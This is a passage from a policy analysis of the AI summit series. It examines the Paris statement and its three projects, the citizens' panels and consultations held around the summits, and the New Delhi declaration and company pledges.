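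Other critics object instead that the summits serve the AI industry. Rights groups and unions argued this at the time of Bletchley, and the AI Now Institute has since argued it about the whole series. These critics may care less about thresholds than about products already on sale.

The Paris text gives them some grounds for complaint as well. Transformer pointed out that on workers and energy, governments had only set up observatories to study the issues. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wanted stronger international efforts against "systemic risks and group-based harms", which covers both complaints. But he also praised parts of the draft, calling the public-interest platform "promising" and the energy observatory an "important step forward" that matched recommendations his organisation had received in a consultation before the summit.

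The evidence that Paris favoured industry is mixed. Google and Salesforce are core partners of the public-interest platform, and the signatories placed no new duties on any company. But the governance working group included more civil society organisations than companies. The signatories also made a commitment to avoid market concentration, which a dominant company would be unlikely to ask for, though nobody is required to act on it.

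### Why the UK and the US did not sign

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but a spokesperson said the text did not "provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or "sufficiently address harder questions around national security" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The prime minister's office also said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*). It denied that the UK was following the United States and pointed out that the UK had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

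The UK's security objection is reasonable if it means criminals or terrorists misusing civilian models, since the Bletchley declaration mentioned biotechnology and cyber-attacks and the Paris statement mentioned neither. It is weaker if it means military AI, because previous summits, including the UK's own, were also limited to civil uses, according to the Paris statement's footnote. The governance objection is also fair, since the statement listed existing forums without specifying what each should do. But the government could have signed such a mild text and asked for more elsewhere. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

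British reactions to the refusal were divided. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the BBC that it risked undercutting the UK's "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, for reasons that had little to do with the government's. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's need for more energy, and valued the chance to keep working closely with American partners.

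The American government did not explain on the day why it had not signed, according to a Reuters report by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, and Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, reported that it declined to give its reasons. RUSI noted wide speculation that the language on diversity and inclusivity had put the Trump administration off. Bradley had suggested as much before the summit. He thought signing would not be in the new administration's interests, and that the UK should "strongly consider" refusing if the US did.

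Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit is the best available guide to American thinking. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", the BBC reported, and said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. The speech explains the administration's general attitude better than it explains the refusal to sign, because the statement contains no new regulation and barely mentions safety. A government with Vance's views had less to object to in Paris than it would have had at Bletchley.

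Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey signed the Bletchley declaration but, like the UK and the US, are not on the Paris list. China is on it, which the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, called a surprise.

### How the hosts and signatories defended the summit

The French hosts defended their general approach more than the wording of the statement. President Emmanuel Macron answered Vance by telling delegates, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, praised the summit as "focused on action", according to the BBC. Macron was arguing for regulation, but the statement creates no rules. Von der Leyen's description fits the three projects better than the rest of the text.

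Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. If she believed this, it would help explain why safety got one paragraph. But that belief was a poor reason to drop testing, which is how governments would find such evidence if it exists.

Australia, a signatory, gave a better defence of the statement. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which was on the steering committee, said the statement "builds on" the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The department also described a separate strand of the summit, "Trust in AI", which covered the network of safety institutes, the international science report and the companies' Seoul commitments. The network held its second meeting in Paris. Governments were therefore still working on safety, and critics who judged the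 summit by its statement alone missed some of that work. But the statement is the text that leaders endorsed, and a government could later cut back its testing without contradicting it.

### The public-interest platform

The platform became Current AI, a non-profit partnership that started on the second day of the summit. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) announced $400 million from the French government, foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, and companies including Google and Salesforce. It lists nine partner countries, eight of which are named as founding members in the statement's footnote. The ninth is Switzerland, which appears in place of India, the summit's co-chair.

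Current AI planned to widen access to data, support open tools, and promote accountability through transparency, auditing and "public engagement". The partners hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation. In July 2025, Current AI (2025) was still advertising for its first chief executive.

A year later, The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reported that Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla, was leading Current AI and that spending had begun. France had put in €100 million, and total commitments were a little over $400 million, hardly more than at the launch. In June 2026, sixteen months after the summit, Current AI gave its first grants to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The grants were worth $3.2 million, less than 1% of the money committed.

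The grants pay for datasets in more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data in their own territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. Bdeir rejected the idea that $3.2 million was too little to matter, saying "Scale is not always the measure." She has a point about languages, because a modest dataset can make a difference to speakers whom the large companies have neglected. She admitted that none of the grantees had fully worked out who should own the data.

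Current AI and the Indian government's language unit also made Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. In July 2026 Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and MIT Media Lab, built in seven weeks. It has agreed with the Japanese company Sakana AI to build open AI tools for the Japanese language and for communities underserved by the big models.

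The platform is very small as an answer to market concentration. Macron said at the launch that it would help to diversify the market. But five large technology companies made capital investments of more than $400 billion in 2025 alone, driven by data centres, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*. Current AI's funders have committed about a thousandth of that in total. The platform may well make AI useful to people whom the market ignores, but it will not change who dominates the market.

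### The energy observatory

The energy observatory has the weakest wording of the three projects and was the quickest to produce something. The IEA reported that its head, Fatih Birol, announced at the summit that the observatory would open on 10 April 2025. It opened two months late, in June. The IEA already existed and had its own statisticians, so nobody had to recruit a chief executive or find partners first.

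The observatory is a public website with data on data centres and their electricity use by region. It also has 20 case studies of AI in the energy sector, which the IEA chose after a public call for submissions. One covers schools in Stockholm that use AI to cut their heating needs. The case studies come from energy and technology companies and show best practice, so they are useful examples but don't measure how AI affects energy use overall. For 2025 and 2026, the agency planned to publish more detailed figures and survey how far energy companies had adopted AI. In the same plan, the IEA admitted that data on planned data centres and how they operate was "patchy".

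The IEA's 2026 report shows why energy belonged on the summit's agenda. Data centres' electricity demand rose by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for total demand. Each AI task is using less power, but more people are using AI, and some uses, such as AI agents, need a lot of energy. The IEA expects data centres' consumption to double by 2030. It also says that data centres are a focus of public worry about energy prices and the environment, and that governments have ways to keep electricity affordable.

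Governments can now see the problem more clearly, but the signatories did not agree to limit data centres' energy use or make companies disclose it. Although the IEA's plan calls for talks that include civil society, the regular meetings it describes are mainly between governments and industry, as is the new forum Birol announced with the 2026 report. The observatory lets people who live near a data centre look up the figures, but gives them no part in those talks.

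### The network of observatories on work

The work project became the Collaborative Network of AI Observatories on the Future of Work. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, runs it with the OECD. *AI@Work Labs* (Kumar, 2026) describes it as a voluntary platform where publicly funded observatories, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge and try to make their methods comparable. Its subjects include job quality, working conditions and algorithmic management, in which software assigns or supervises work. Australia joined at the summit.

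One member is itself a network of five research labs in Brazil, Canada, France, Poland and the UK. The British lab, IFOW, takes part even though the UK did not sign the statement. The labs had been working together since February 2024, a year before the Paris summit, which gave their network an international connection but did not create it.

The labs study real workplaces, so researchers can learn things that employment statistics would not show, such as whether a new scheduling system makes a nurse's shifts easier or more exhausting. The labs particularly want to hear from employees who are not managers, whose views Kumar describes as underrepresented in debates about AI.

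Their first annual report, published in January 2026, mainly prepares for that research, with a review of existing studies and a survey of the five labs' interests. Kumar found plenty of research on how individual employees react to AI, such as whether they trust it or find it stressful, but much less on how those reactions change over time or depend on power within the organisation. The labs share an interest in job quality, training and the governance of AI at work, and could run joint projects on these subjects. The governments that signed in Paris have no duty to respond to the results.

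## Citizens' panels and consultations held around the summits

Organisers tried to involve the public in the debate around two of the summits. In the week of the Bletchley summit, Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the critical open letter, ran the People's Panel on AI, in which eleven members of the public studied the subject and wrote recommendations. The panel reported two days after governments agreed the Bletchley text. Before the Paris summit, Make.org, a French organisation that runs online consultations, invited anyone to propose ideas and vote on other people's, and 11,661 people took part. This consultation finished in time to influence the text governments signed, but there is little sign that it did.

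### The People's Panel on AI

The panel's members came from across England. According to Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, they talked to experts, discussed their own experience, went to sessions of the AI Fringe and followed news from the summit. The Fringe was separate from the official summit, and its organisers wanted to take the discussion beyond frontier safety and include groups that such debates usually leave out.

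On 3 November, members presented seven recommendations:

- a global governing body for AI, made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of poorer countries
- a British system of governance in which experts supply evidence, and citizens and the government then work with them on decisions
- a campaign to raise awareness of the risks and opportunities of AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities
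- training for people whose work AI changes, perhaps with money from employers
- a continuing national conversation about AI, for which the panel would stay in existence
- an inclusive effort to describe a life in which AI serves human needs
- openness "at all times", for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, which would protect trade secrets but which people could open when something went wrong

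Most of these proposals are aims rather than plans. The training proposal is the only one with a suggested source of funding, and the flight recorder is the only technical idea.

Members were also glad that speakers that week had discussed jobs, education, elections and the creative industries, and that some had questioned whether AI was a good idea at all. They wanted to hear more about climate, the power of technologists, the role of citizens, and current harms, particularly through social media. They also wanted practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. The summit's organisers and critics had been arguing over how much attention to give present harms and future catastrophes, and the panel asked for more on both.

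### Too late for Bletchley

Since the declaration came out first, the panel cannot have influenced it. A comparison can still show how far the two were apart.

The panel wanted a global governing body with citizens on it, whereas the signatories promised only to continue a dialogue and support a research network. The declaration gives the general public no role, although the panel had asked for citizens to be "at the heart of decision making". The two are closest on openness, because the signatories encouraged developers to be open about potentially harmful capabilities. That covers part of the flight recorder's purpose, but the signatories did not propose any way to examine a model after an accident.

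The Seoul texts are a fairer test because governments wrote them six months later. Ministers in Seoul committed to promoting AI education and welcomed efforts to explore retraining, so two of the panel's seven subjects appear. But many other people were proposing the same things, and the texts do not mention the panel. Ministers did not take up the panel's more unusual requests, which were for a governing body and for citizens to share in decisions.

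Davies says techUK (a trade body for technology companies), Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Google "and others" responded to the panel at its presentation. He mentions no government response, or promise of one. He asked everyone present which recommendations they could commit to championing, and promised to pass their answers to the panel members. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, praised the list and told the panel that "we haven't heard enough from the people", but he had no power to carry out the recommendations.

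The panel had asked for a lasting place in a national conversation, and researchers later gave it further work. According to UKAIRS, a British symposium on AI research, a project called Public Voices in AI worked with the panel as an example of how to include the public. The project also surveyed more than 3,500 people about AI and reviewed over 300 existing studies of public attitudes.

### What a panel of eleven can show

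Organisers of citizens' panels often choose members by lot. They typically send invitations to randomly chosen addresses, ask those who reply for details such as age, sex and education, and then draw a group that resembles the wider population. A lottery helps prevent the keenest and best connected people from taking all the seats, but because people can refuse, those who accept are probably more interested in the subject than their neighbours.

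Eleven people are too few to serve as an opinion poll, even if they are chosen at random. If one adult in ten holds a particular view, there is a 31% chance that a random group of eleven will include nobody who holds it. If seven of the eleven backed a training fund, support in the whole population could plausibly be between about 35% and 85%.

A panel is better than a survey at showing what people think, and why, once they have had time to learn about a subject. Someone who answers a survey about AI governance may never have considered the question before, whereas a panel member has heard several answers, listened to other members object to them, and had a week to change their mind. If members who strongly disagreed at first reach a compromise, politicians have some reason to think the wider public could accept it too.

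The result also depends on who the members hear from. The panel's most insistent demand was for citizens to have a say over AI, which its organiser, Connected by Data, also campaigns for. Members may well have reached that view on their own, since people who have just spent a week on a subject often think others like them should be consulted. But a second panel with a different organiser would have made the finding more convincing.

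### The consultation before Paris

Make.org ran the Paris consultation with the university Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute at the École normale supérieure, The Future Society and the French Digital Council, an official advisory body. They partnered with the French presidency, according to Make.org's announcement of the results, *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*.

From mid-September to 4 November 2024, participants answered a single question, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, which is also the title of Make.org's 2024 report. Anyone could submit a proposal, usually a sentence long, and others could agree, disagree or vote neutrally. Participants submitted 575 proposals, of which Make.org accepted 502, and cast 121,325 votes. Make.org's results page of the same title gives 649 proposals but the same number of votes. By comparison, 45 people had joined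 the OECD's consultation on thresholds that summer.

*The power of consensus* describes how Make.org finds participants through targeted media campaigns and partner organisations. This method draws in far more people than a panel can, but the participants selected themselves, since they had to see the campaign and be interested enough to respond.

The age figures on the results page show some of the effect. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population. Those aged 25 to 44, most of whom have decades of work ahead of them, cast only 18% of the votes but make up 29% of the population. These are shares of votes, not voters, so a few very active older voters may account for part of the gap. The balance between men and women was much closer, with men casting 50% of the votes, women 46% and non-binary people 4%.

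The large number of participants does not fix this. A random sample of 11,661 people would measure opinion to within about one percentage point, but that assumes everyone had an equal chance of being selected. If younger workers stay away, doubling the number of participants makes the result more precise, but the group is still unrepresentative.

Participants also did not each consider all 502 proposals. They cast about ten votes each on average. A later French consultation on AI, *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?*, ended in October 2025. It had almost three times as many participants (33,922), but they cast an average of only three votes each. The number of participants is therefore a poor guide to how much thought went into a consultation.

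### How Make.org measured agreement

Make.org's report sorted the proposals by their votes. Proposals with more than 60% in favour went into the "consensus zone", and those with more than 60% against counted as rejected. Other proposals with less than 60% in favour and more than 15% against went into the "controversy zone". Make.org set aside proposals with more than 40% neutral votes.

The analysts then tightened the limits to remove borderline cases. Consensus now required over 63% in favour, and controversy required under 55% in favour and over 20% against. The analysts grouped similar proposals by hand into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

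This is a clear and repeatable method, but the limits are a matter of choice, and "controversial" covers very different results. The most contested proposals on the results page include these:

| Proposal | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Support retraining to prepare workers for AI | 53% | 29% |
| Stop using AI, because of its "perverse uses" | 49% | 39% |
| Ban AI outright | 44% | 38% |
| Simplify all administrative procedures with AI | 43% | 43% |
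| Use AI as a "cost killer" in parts of the administration | 40% | 44% |
| Help judges manage sentences for repeat offenders | 33% | 55% |
| Bring AI management tools into hospitals to save money | 28% | 59% |

Voters split evenly on administrative procedures but opposed the hospital proposal by two to one. The hospital proposal missed the "rejected" category by a couple of percentage points.

The method also cannot show how people would choose between conflicting goals. A participant could agree to both stricter rules and faster use of AI in medicine without deciding what should happen if the rules delayed a useful product. Panel organisers can make members debate that choice.

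### What participants agreed on

The four ideas with the most support on the results page all concern control over AI. Monitoring AI's spread and defining its role in society had 86% agreement, a common global approach to ethics and governance 85%, protecting democracy 84%, and stronger legal frameworks 81%. Other popular ideas include protecting personal data, labelling AI-generated content, funding research on bias, limiting environmental damage and using AI in medical diagnosis.

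Participants were much more divided over particular uses. The consultation's largest group of proposals, 56 in all, was about using AI to make paperwork easier, and it was among the controversial ideas. A smaller group, on introducing AI into public services gradually while keeping people involved, was popular. Those conditions probably made the difference, since many people will accept software that helps an official but not software that replaces one.

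Participants agreed that governments should prevent widespread job losses and help those who lose their jobs. General retraining programmes were among the controversial ideas, partly because some of the proposals in this group accepted that jobs would disappear and presented AI as a good thing. This disagreement is awkward for governments, whose summit texts have covered retraining more than job losses. The People's Panel, by contrast, wanted training so that nobody would be "left behind".

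Nearly half of those who voted on the proposal to stop using AI agreed with it. Participants chose to take part, so the vote does not show what share of French people want to stop, but it is hard to dismiss as the view of a tiny fringe. No summit declaration so far has treated stopping as an option.

### How citizens' ideas became recommendations

The Future Society ran a separate consultation of more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations. The organisers combined the results of the two consultations into five priorities: global governance, shared safety standards, AI education, the environment, and AI for public needs.

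Each priority came with proposals, including an international scientific panel on AI risks, a report card on whether companies keep their commitments, clear thresholds for oversight, a task force on disruption to work, a "GreenAI Leaderboard" ranking models by sustainability, and mandatory efficiency standards.

Many of these may not have come from the public. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* describes the expert input as "crucial" to making the recommendations concrete. OpenMined, which works on ways to audit AI while protecting privacy, describes its own contribution on auditing and transparency in *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit*. Thresholds are not among the 15 ideas popular with citizens, although some participants wanted to keep AI out of particular fields, such as recruitment and weapons.

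Participants voted on their own one-sentence proposals, not on the final recommendations. Experts can reasonably turn a general wish into a workable proposal, but a politician who cites "10,000 citizens" in support of a company report card is claiming more than the votes show.

Axel Dauchez, the founder of Make.org, also overstated the exercise's novelty when he called it the first chance to see what citizens think about AI and "a world premiere at this level". The People's Panel had met a year earlier, and researchers had been surveying public attitudes to AI for years. The Future Society made the narrower and more plausible claim that no earlier global AI summit had consulted so many people while preparing.

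### What reached the Paris statement

The organisers presented the joint results on 9 December 2024, at a meeting at the OECD's Paris headquarters. EU officials saw a draft of the summit statement on 14 January, so the French hosts had at least five weeks to use the results.

| What the consultation asked for | What governments signed |
|---|---|
| Stronger laws on how people use AI | No new rules; earlier voluntary commitments "noted" |
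| Global governance and regular scientific reports | A reaffirmed promise of a UN dialogue and scientific panel |
| Less environmental damage | Sustainability as a priority, and a welcome for an energy observatory |
| Action to prevent job losses | Good effects on work as a priority, and a network to study them; no mention of job losses |
| More research on bias | No mention of bias |
| A report card on companies, and thresholds | Neither |

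The two documents share several subjects. One is the energy observatory, which Nick Moës had linked to the consultation. Another is the public-interest AI platform, which resembles the consultation's proposal for an "AI Commons Initiative".

However, similar ideas are weak evidence that the consultation influenced the text. Governments had already made the promise about the UN panel. In Seoul, ministers had already written about energy, and work was one of the summit's own five topics. The platform's founders had their funding by February and had probably started well before December. If the consultation had shaped the text, one would expect to find some of its distinctive ideas there, but the leaderboard, the report card and the task force are all missing. The demand with the clearest public support, for stronger law, is missing too.

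The consultation may still have had some influence in private. For example, a working group could have read the results and kept a paragraph on sustainability that it would otherwise have cut. Nobody outside the negotiations can check this, because the signatories did not mention the consultation.

The organisers had not promised participants a reply. Make.org's report says only that the results will be analysed and submitted to the summit's working groups. Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for the summit, thanked participants in the announcement and said she was glad they were "calling us to action because it is the aim of the Summit". She did not say which proposals the hosts would accept or when they would explain their choice.

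The clearest effect was on civil society organisations. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank on digital policy, describes an official side event on 11 February and a later survey, both of which built on the findings. Connected by Data co-organised the event.

### Objections to asking the public

Cost is the most practical objection. A panel needs rooms, facilitators and several days of each member's time, and an international one would also need interpreters and travel. An online vote costs much less per person but still needs funding. In Paris the supporters included the insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent, which both have an interest in how governments treat AI. There is no sign that their support secured them a favourable result. One proposal, posted under the name "Axa" and calling for people to learn to use AI at work, divided voters by 45% to 38%.

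France also had a cheaper way to include citizens chosen by lot. According to *IA la voie citoyenne*, a report from CIANum, the country's council on AI and digital affairs, some were taking part in a temporary commission on AI at the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an official advisory assembly. The summit's hosts could have asked them to comment on the draft statement at little extra cost.

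Another objection is that the public knows too little, which some respondents to the OECD's consultation also suspected. The objection has some force, since eleven people cannot learn in a week how to test a model for knowledge of pathogens. But the panel proposed that scientists, companies and civil society supply the evidence, and that citizens help decide what to do about it. Members compared this to jury service, in which people without legal training hear evidence and make decisions that can change someone's life. The comparison is imperfect because "how should the world govern AI?" is far more open-ended than the narrow question a jury answers under a judge's direction. A panel would probably be more useful if officials gave it one paragraph of a draft declaration and asked whether the promise in it was strong enough.

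Some critics accept that the public can contribute but suspect that governments consult it only for show. Both cases give them evidence. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of British adults said they did not have a meaningful say in government decisions on AI, and proposes a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* argues that without public participation, AI governance will lack legitimacy and may provoke a backlash. That prediction comes from people who favour participation, but a consultation that officials visibly ignore seems unlikely to reduce the risk of a backlash.

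Two inexpensive changes would answer much of this criticism. Organisers could finish their work before governments start drafting, as Make.org did and the People's Panel could not. The host government could also promise in advance to publish a short reply to each main recommendation. It could still reject stronger laws or a company report card, but it would have to explain why to the people who asked for them.

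## The New Delhi Declaration, 2026: wider access, voluntary measures and no mention of risk

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first in the series held in a developing country. The US and the UK, which had refused to sign in Paris, both endorsed its declaration. But the text is the mildest so far. The signatories mostly "take note of" voluntary platforms, charters and playbooks, and the word "risk" does not appear. As in Seoul, companies made the firmest promise.

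### The seven pillars

The declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, has a preamble, seven sections and a conclusion. Each section covers one of the summit's seven pillars, or "chakras", and each pillar had its own working group. In most sections, the signatories describe something useful that AI could do and then acknowledge a voluntary project on the subject.

| Pillar | Project | Wording | Step |
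|---|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note of" it | 1, recognises |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for sharing successful uses of AI | "take note of" it | 1, recognises |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, for sharing testing tools | "recognize the development of" it | 1, recognises |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note of" it | 1, recognises |
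| Access for social empowerment | An unnamed platform for exchanging knowledge | "take note of the development of" it | 1, recognises |
| Human capital | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook | "take note of" them, while "encouraging international collaboration" on skills | 1 for the projects, 2 for skills |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles and a playbook on energy-efficient AI | "recognize that" the principles "would guide us"; "take note of" the playbook | 1, recognises |

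The preamble and conclusion are slightly stronger. The signatories say they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity and "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". Neither statement specifies an action, so both are intentions. Nothing in the declaration reaches step 3, whereas governments made at least one promise at that level at each earlier summit.

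A government could also take note of a project without joining it. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, reports that 22 countries signed the charter on the diffusion of AI and 24 endorsed the reskilling principles. The declaration lists 90 countries, so most of them only took note of these documents. Nigeria endorsed the Trusted AI Commons, according to CPPR, but is not among the declaration's signatories.

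Some of the projects have more content than the declaration suggests. Derechos Digitales' *AI Impact Summit* (2026), a column by a Latin American digital rights group, finds that the charter offers "important guidance" on digital inclusion, open standards, AI skills and languages that models handle badly. The group objects that the charter's first goal is to build AI capacity, without regard for the effects on workers, the environment or human rights.

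The Global AI Impact Commons has a different weakness, which is its focus on successes. The signatories describe it as a platform for copying and expanding "successful AI use cases". A health ministry could use it to learn how another country used AI to read chest X-rays, for example. But an official deciding whether to automate welfare payments would learn at least as much from a country that tried this and had to stop.

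### Counting the words

These counts cover the whole declaration, including its headings but not the list of signatories.

| Word or phrase | Uses |
|---|---|
| "voluntary" | 10 |
| "take note of" | 6 |
| "secure" or "security" | 4 |
| "non-binding" | 3 |
| "public" | 3 |
| "multistakeholder" | 2 |
| "risk", "harm", "safe" or "safety" | 0 |
| "human rights", "privacy", "bias" or "discrimination" | 0 |
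| "transparency" or "accountability" | 0 |
| "civil society" | 0 |

A word count can mislead, because people can discuss a danger without calling it one. The New Delhi signatories come close to this twice. They recognise "the growing demands of AI on energy, infrastructure, and natural resources", which amount to a harm, though they don't call them that. They also say it is important to better understand "the potential security aspects" of AI, where the usual word would be "risks" rather than "aspects".

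Press reports made the declaration sound more comprehensive than it is. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) listed ethical safeguards and transparency among its ambitions, but neither appears in the text. The closest wording is "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

During the preparations, one of the seven pillars was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and the OECD still used that name in its account of a session on 17 February. In the declaration, the heading is "Secure and Trusted AI". *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues at the think tank Carnegie India, traces this change across the summit series, from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi.

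The difference matters because security usually means protection against attackers, while a system can be unsafe with no attacker involved. The OECD's examples from that session are an AI system that gives biased medical advice and one that invents legal precedents. Either system could harm people who rely on it, even if nobody had hacked it.

The declaration does not mention risk, but India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, did when he opened the summit. He said that countries "must also find collective solutions for mitigating risks" and spoke of placing "human safety and dignity at the heart of AI", Global Government Forum reported. By then it was too late to add those words to the declaration. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February differs from the final text only in small corrections, such as the spelling of "complementarity".

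Diplomats may have chosen mild language to win over the US. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech at the summit. According to Nolan, the declaration was due on Friday 20 February but came out late on Saturday, with both American and Chinese endorsement. Since the wording had hardly changed for eleven days, the delay was probably about who would sign. The European governments that had wanted rules in Paris also accepted the mild language.

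### Why exclusion from AI can be a societal harm

The declaration does cover several societal matters. The signatories want AI resources and internet connections to be affordable, and they call for better vocational training, AI literacy, training for public officials and energy-efficient systems. They also want more "public awareness of AI capabilities", but do not mention awareness of its limits or failures.

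There is a good case for treating lack of access to AI as a harm in its own right. If AI makes doctors, teachers and small firms more productive in some countries but not others, the gap between those countries will grow, even if no AI system malfunctions.

Language is the clearest example. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that large language models do not work equally well across the world's roughly 7,000 languages. A health chatbot that is accurate in English could give worse advice in Tagalog, and Tagalog speakers may have no way of knowing.

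Another argument concerns dependence on foreign suppliers. The US and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. At the summit, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral AI, argued that every government and hospital using AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Mistral sells an alternative to American models, so he had a commercial reason to argue this. But four months later the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which showed that the danger was real.

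The signatories present access as an opportunity, without making this argument or saying who lacks access and why. As Nolan observes, they avoided the fact that a few countries and companies hold the computing power, data and expertise. Governments at the Paris summit had at least named market concentration as something to avoid.

Wider access to AI also does not help people whom AI systems harm directly. In 2024 Amnesty International documented an automated system in the Indian state of Telangana that denied thousands of people support with food, income and housing. They needed a way to correct wrong decisions, but the declaration does not mention errors or appeals.

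The passage on energy has a similar gap. Derechos Digitales complains that governments promoted energy-efficient systems but left out the social and environmental effects of data centres. The signatories also hope that affordable systems will expand access, but wider use could cancel out the energy savings.

### The Trusted AI Commons

The Trusted AI Commons is the part of the declaration closest to safety testing. CPPR describes it as an open collection of technical resources, including tests and benchmarks, guides to red teaming, auditing tools and methods for reducing bias. Anyone could use it, but its creators intended it particularly for countries with few resources. They reasoned that governments broadly agree on the principles of responsible AI, but many lack the tools, money and staff to apply them.

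India would host a small secretariat. An informal steering group would meet twice a year, and volunteers would contribute the material. By the end of February, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the framework, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and the UK. The US had not endorsed it, although it had signed the declaration that recognises the Commons.

CPPR gives the example of officials in Nigeria or Tanzania who want to know whether an AI system for government procurement is fair. Without shared tools, they might have to trust the seller. With the Commons, they could find a suitable benchmark, adapt it to local conditions and run it before signing the contract. They would still need people who could interpret the results, data that resembled their own cases, and a seller willing to give them access.

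The Commons therefore helps others to test but does no testing itself, unlike the institutes that governments set up after Bletchley. No country has to use it, and no developer has to submit a model. It is better suited than those institutes to addressing bias in hiring or welfare software, because buyers can run the tests where they use the software. CPPR warns that the Commons may not produce AI that people trust if it stays a repository without a binding agreement to audit systems in use.

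Work to fill the collection began at the summit. On 17 February the OECD, the UK's AI Security Institute, Mozilla, Mistral AI and others invited developers to submit open-source tools by 31 March. The OECD would list the selected tools in its catalogue, and the submissions would also inform the "forthcoming" Commons. The organisers' first example of an unsafe system was one that gave biased medical advice, although the UK government had told the British institute a year earlier not to focus on bias.

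The OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs' Summary Statement 2026* (2026) records that the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 44 countries that works through the OECD, also planned to contribute to the Commons. Separately, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI to study safety and train researchers in developing countries. *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, reports the launch but gives no budget.

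### The two company pledges

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges by AI companies. The Asia Group names 11 of the companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. CPPR puts the total at 13.

The first pledge is to publish evidence of how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Companies would release statistics based on anonymised and aggregated data, directly or through international collaborations, as Kumar (2026) reported in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*. According to The Asia Group, the companies agreed to publish by the next summit, in June 2027. The pledge reaches step 4 because it names an action and has a date, which puts it higher than anything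 in the governments' declaration.

Such data would be useful because a company can see how many of its users ask for help with bookkeeping, in which countries, and whether the number is rising. Labour statistics would take much longer to show this. Amber Sinha, a critic of the summit, accepts in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (2026) that the data could be valuable to policymakers well beyond India.

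But usage data cannot show whether a bookkeeper kept her job. Researchers would have to combine it with employment and pay records held by governments and employers. Companies also decide which statistics to release and how to categorize them, so one company's "office work" may not match another's. The pledge would be more useful if the companies first agreed on common categories.

The second pledge is to improve testing across languages and cultures. Companies and governments would work together on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for languages that current tests cover too little. Global Government Forum reports that the companies kept "flexibility" over their tools and methods. The pledge has a named action but no firm date, so it reaches step 3.

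Bhatia and colleagues call the second pledge "a massive step forward" and explain why current tests are inadequate. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Others have benchmarks translated from English, which can miss what local people need to know. Tuberculosis is common in India but much rarer in Western countries, so a translated health test may contain few of the questions that Indian patients ask.

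They recommend involving local people from the start. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project did this for a set of tests called Samiksha. Community health workers in India explained which terms people use, how they look for health information and how long they want answers to be. Singapore's exercise on cultural bias had also begun with local experts.

Bhatia and colleagues also want independent researchers to run tests, with legal protection when they act in good faith, and companies to publish their own test results. They fear the pledge could otherwise become "a mere box-checking exercise". As described in published accounts, the pledge requires neither step.

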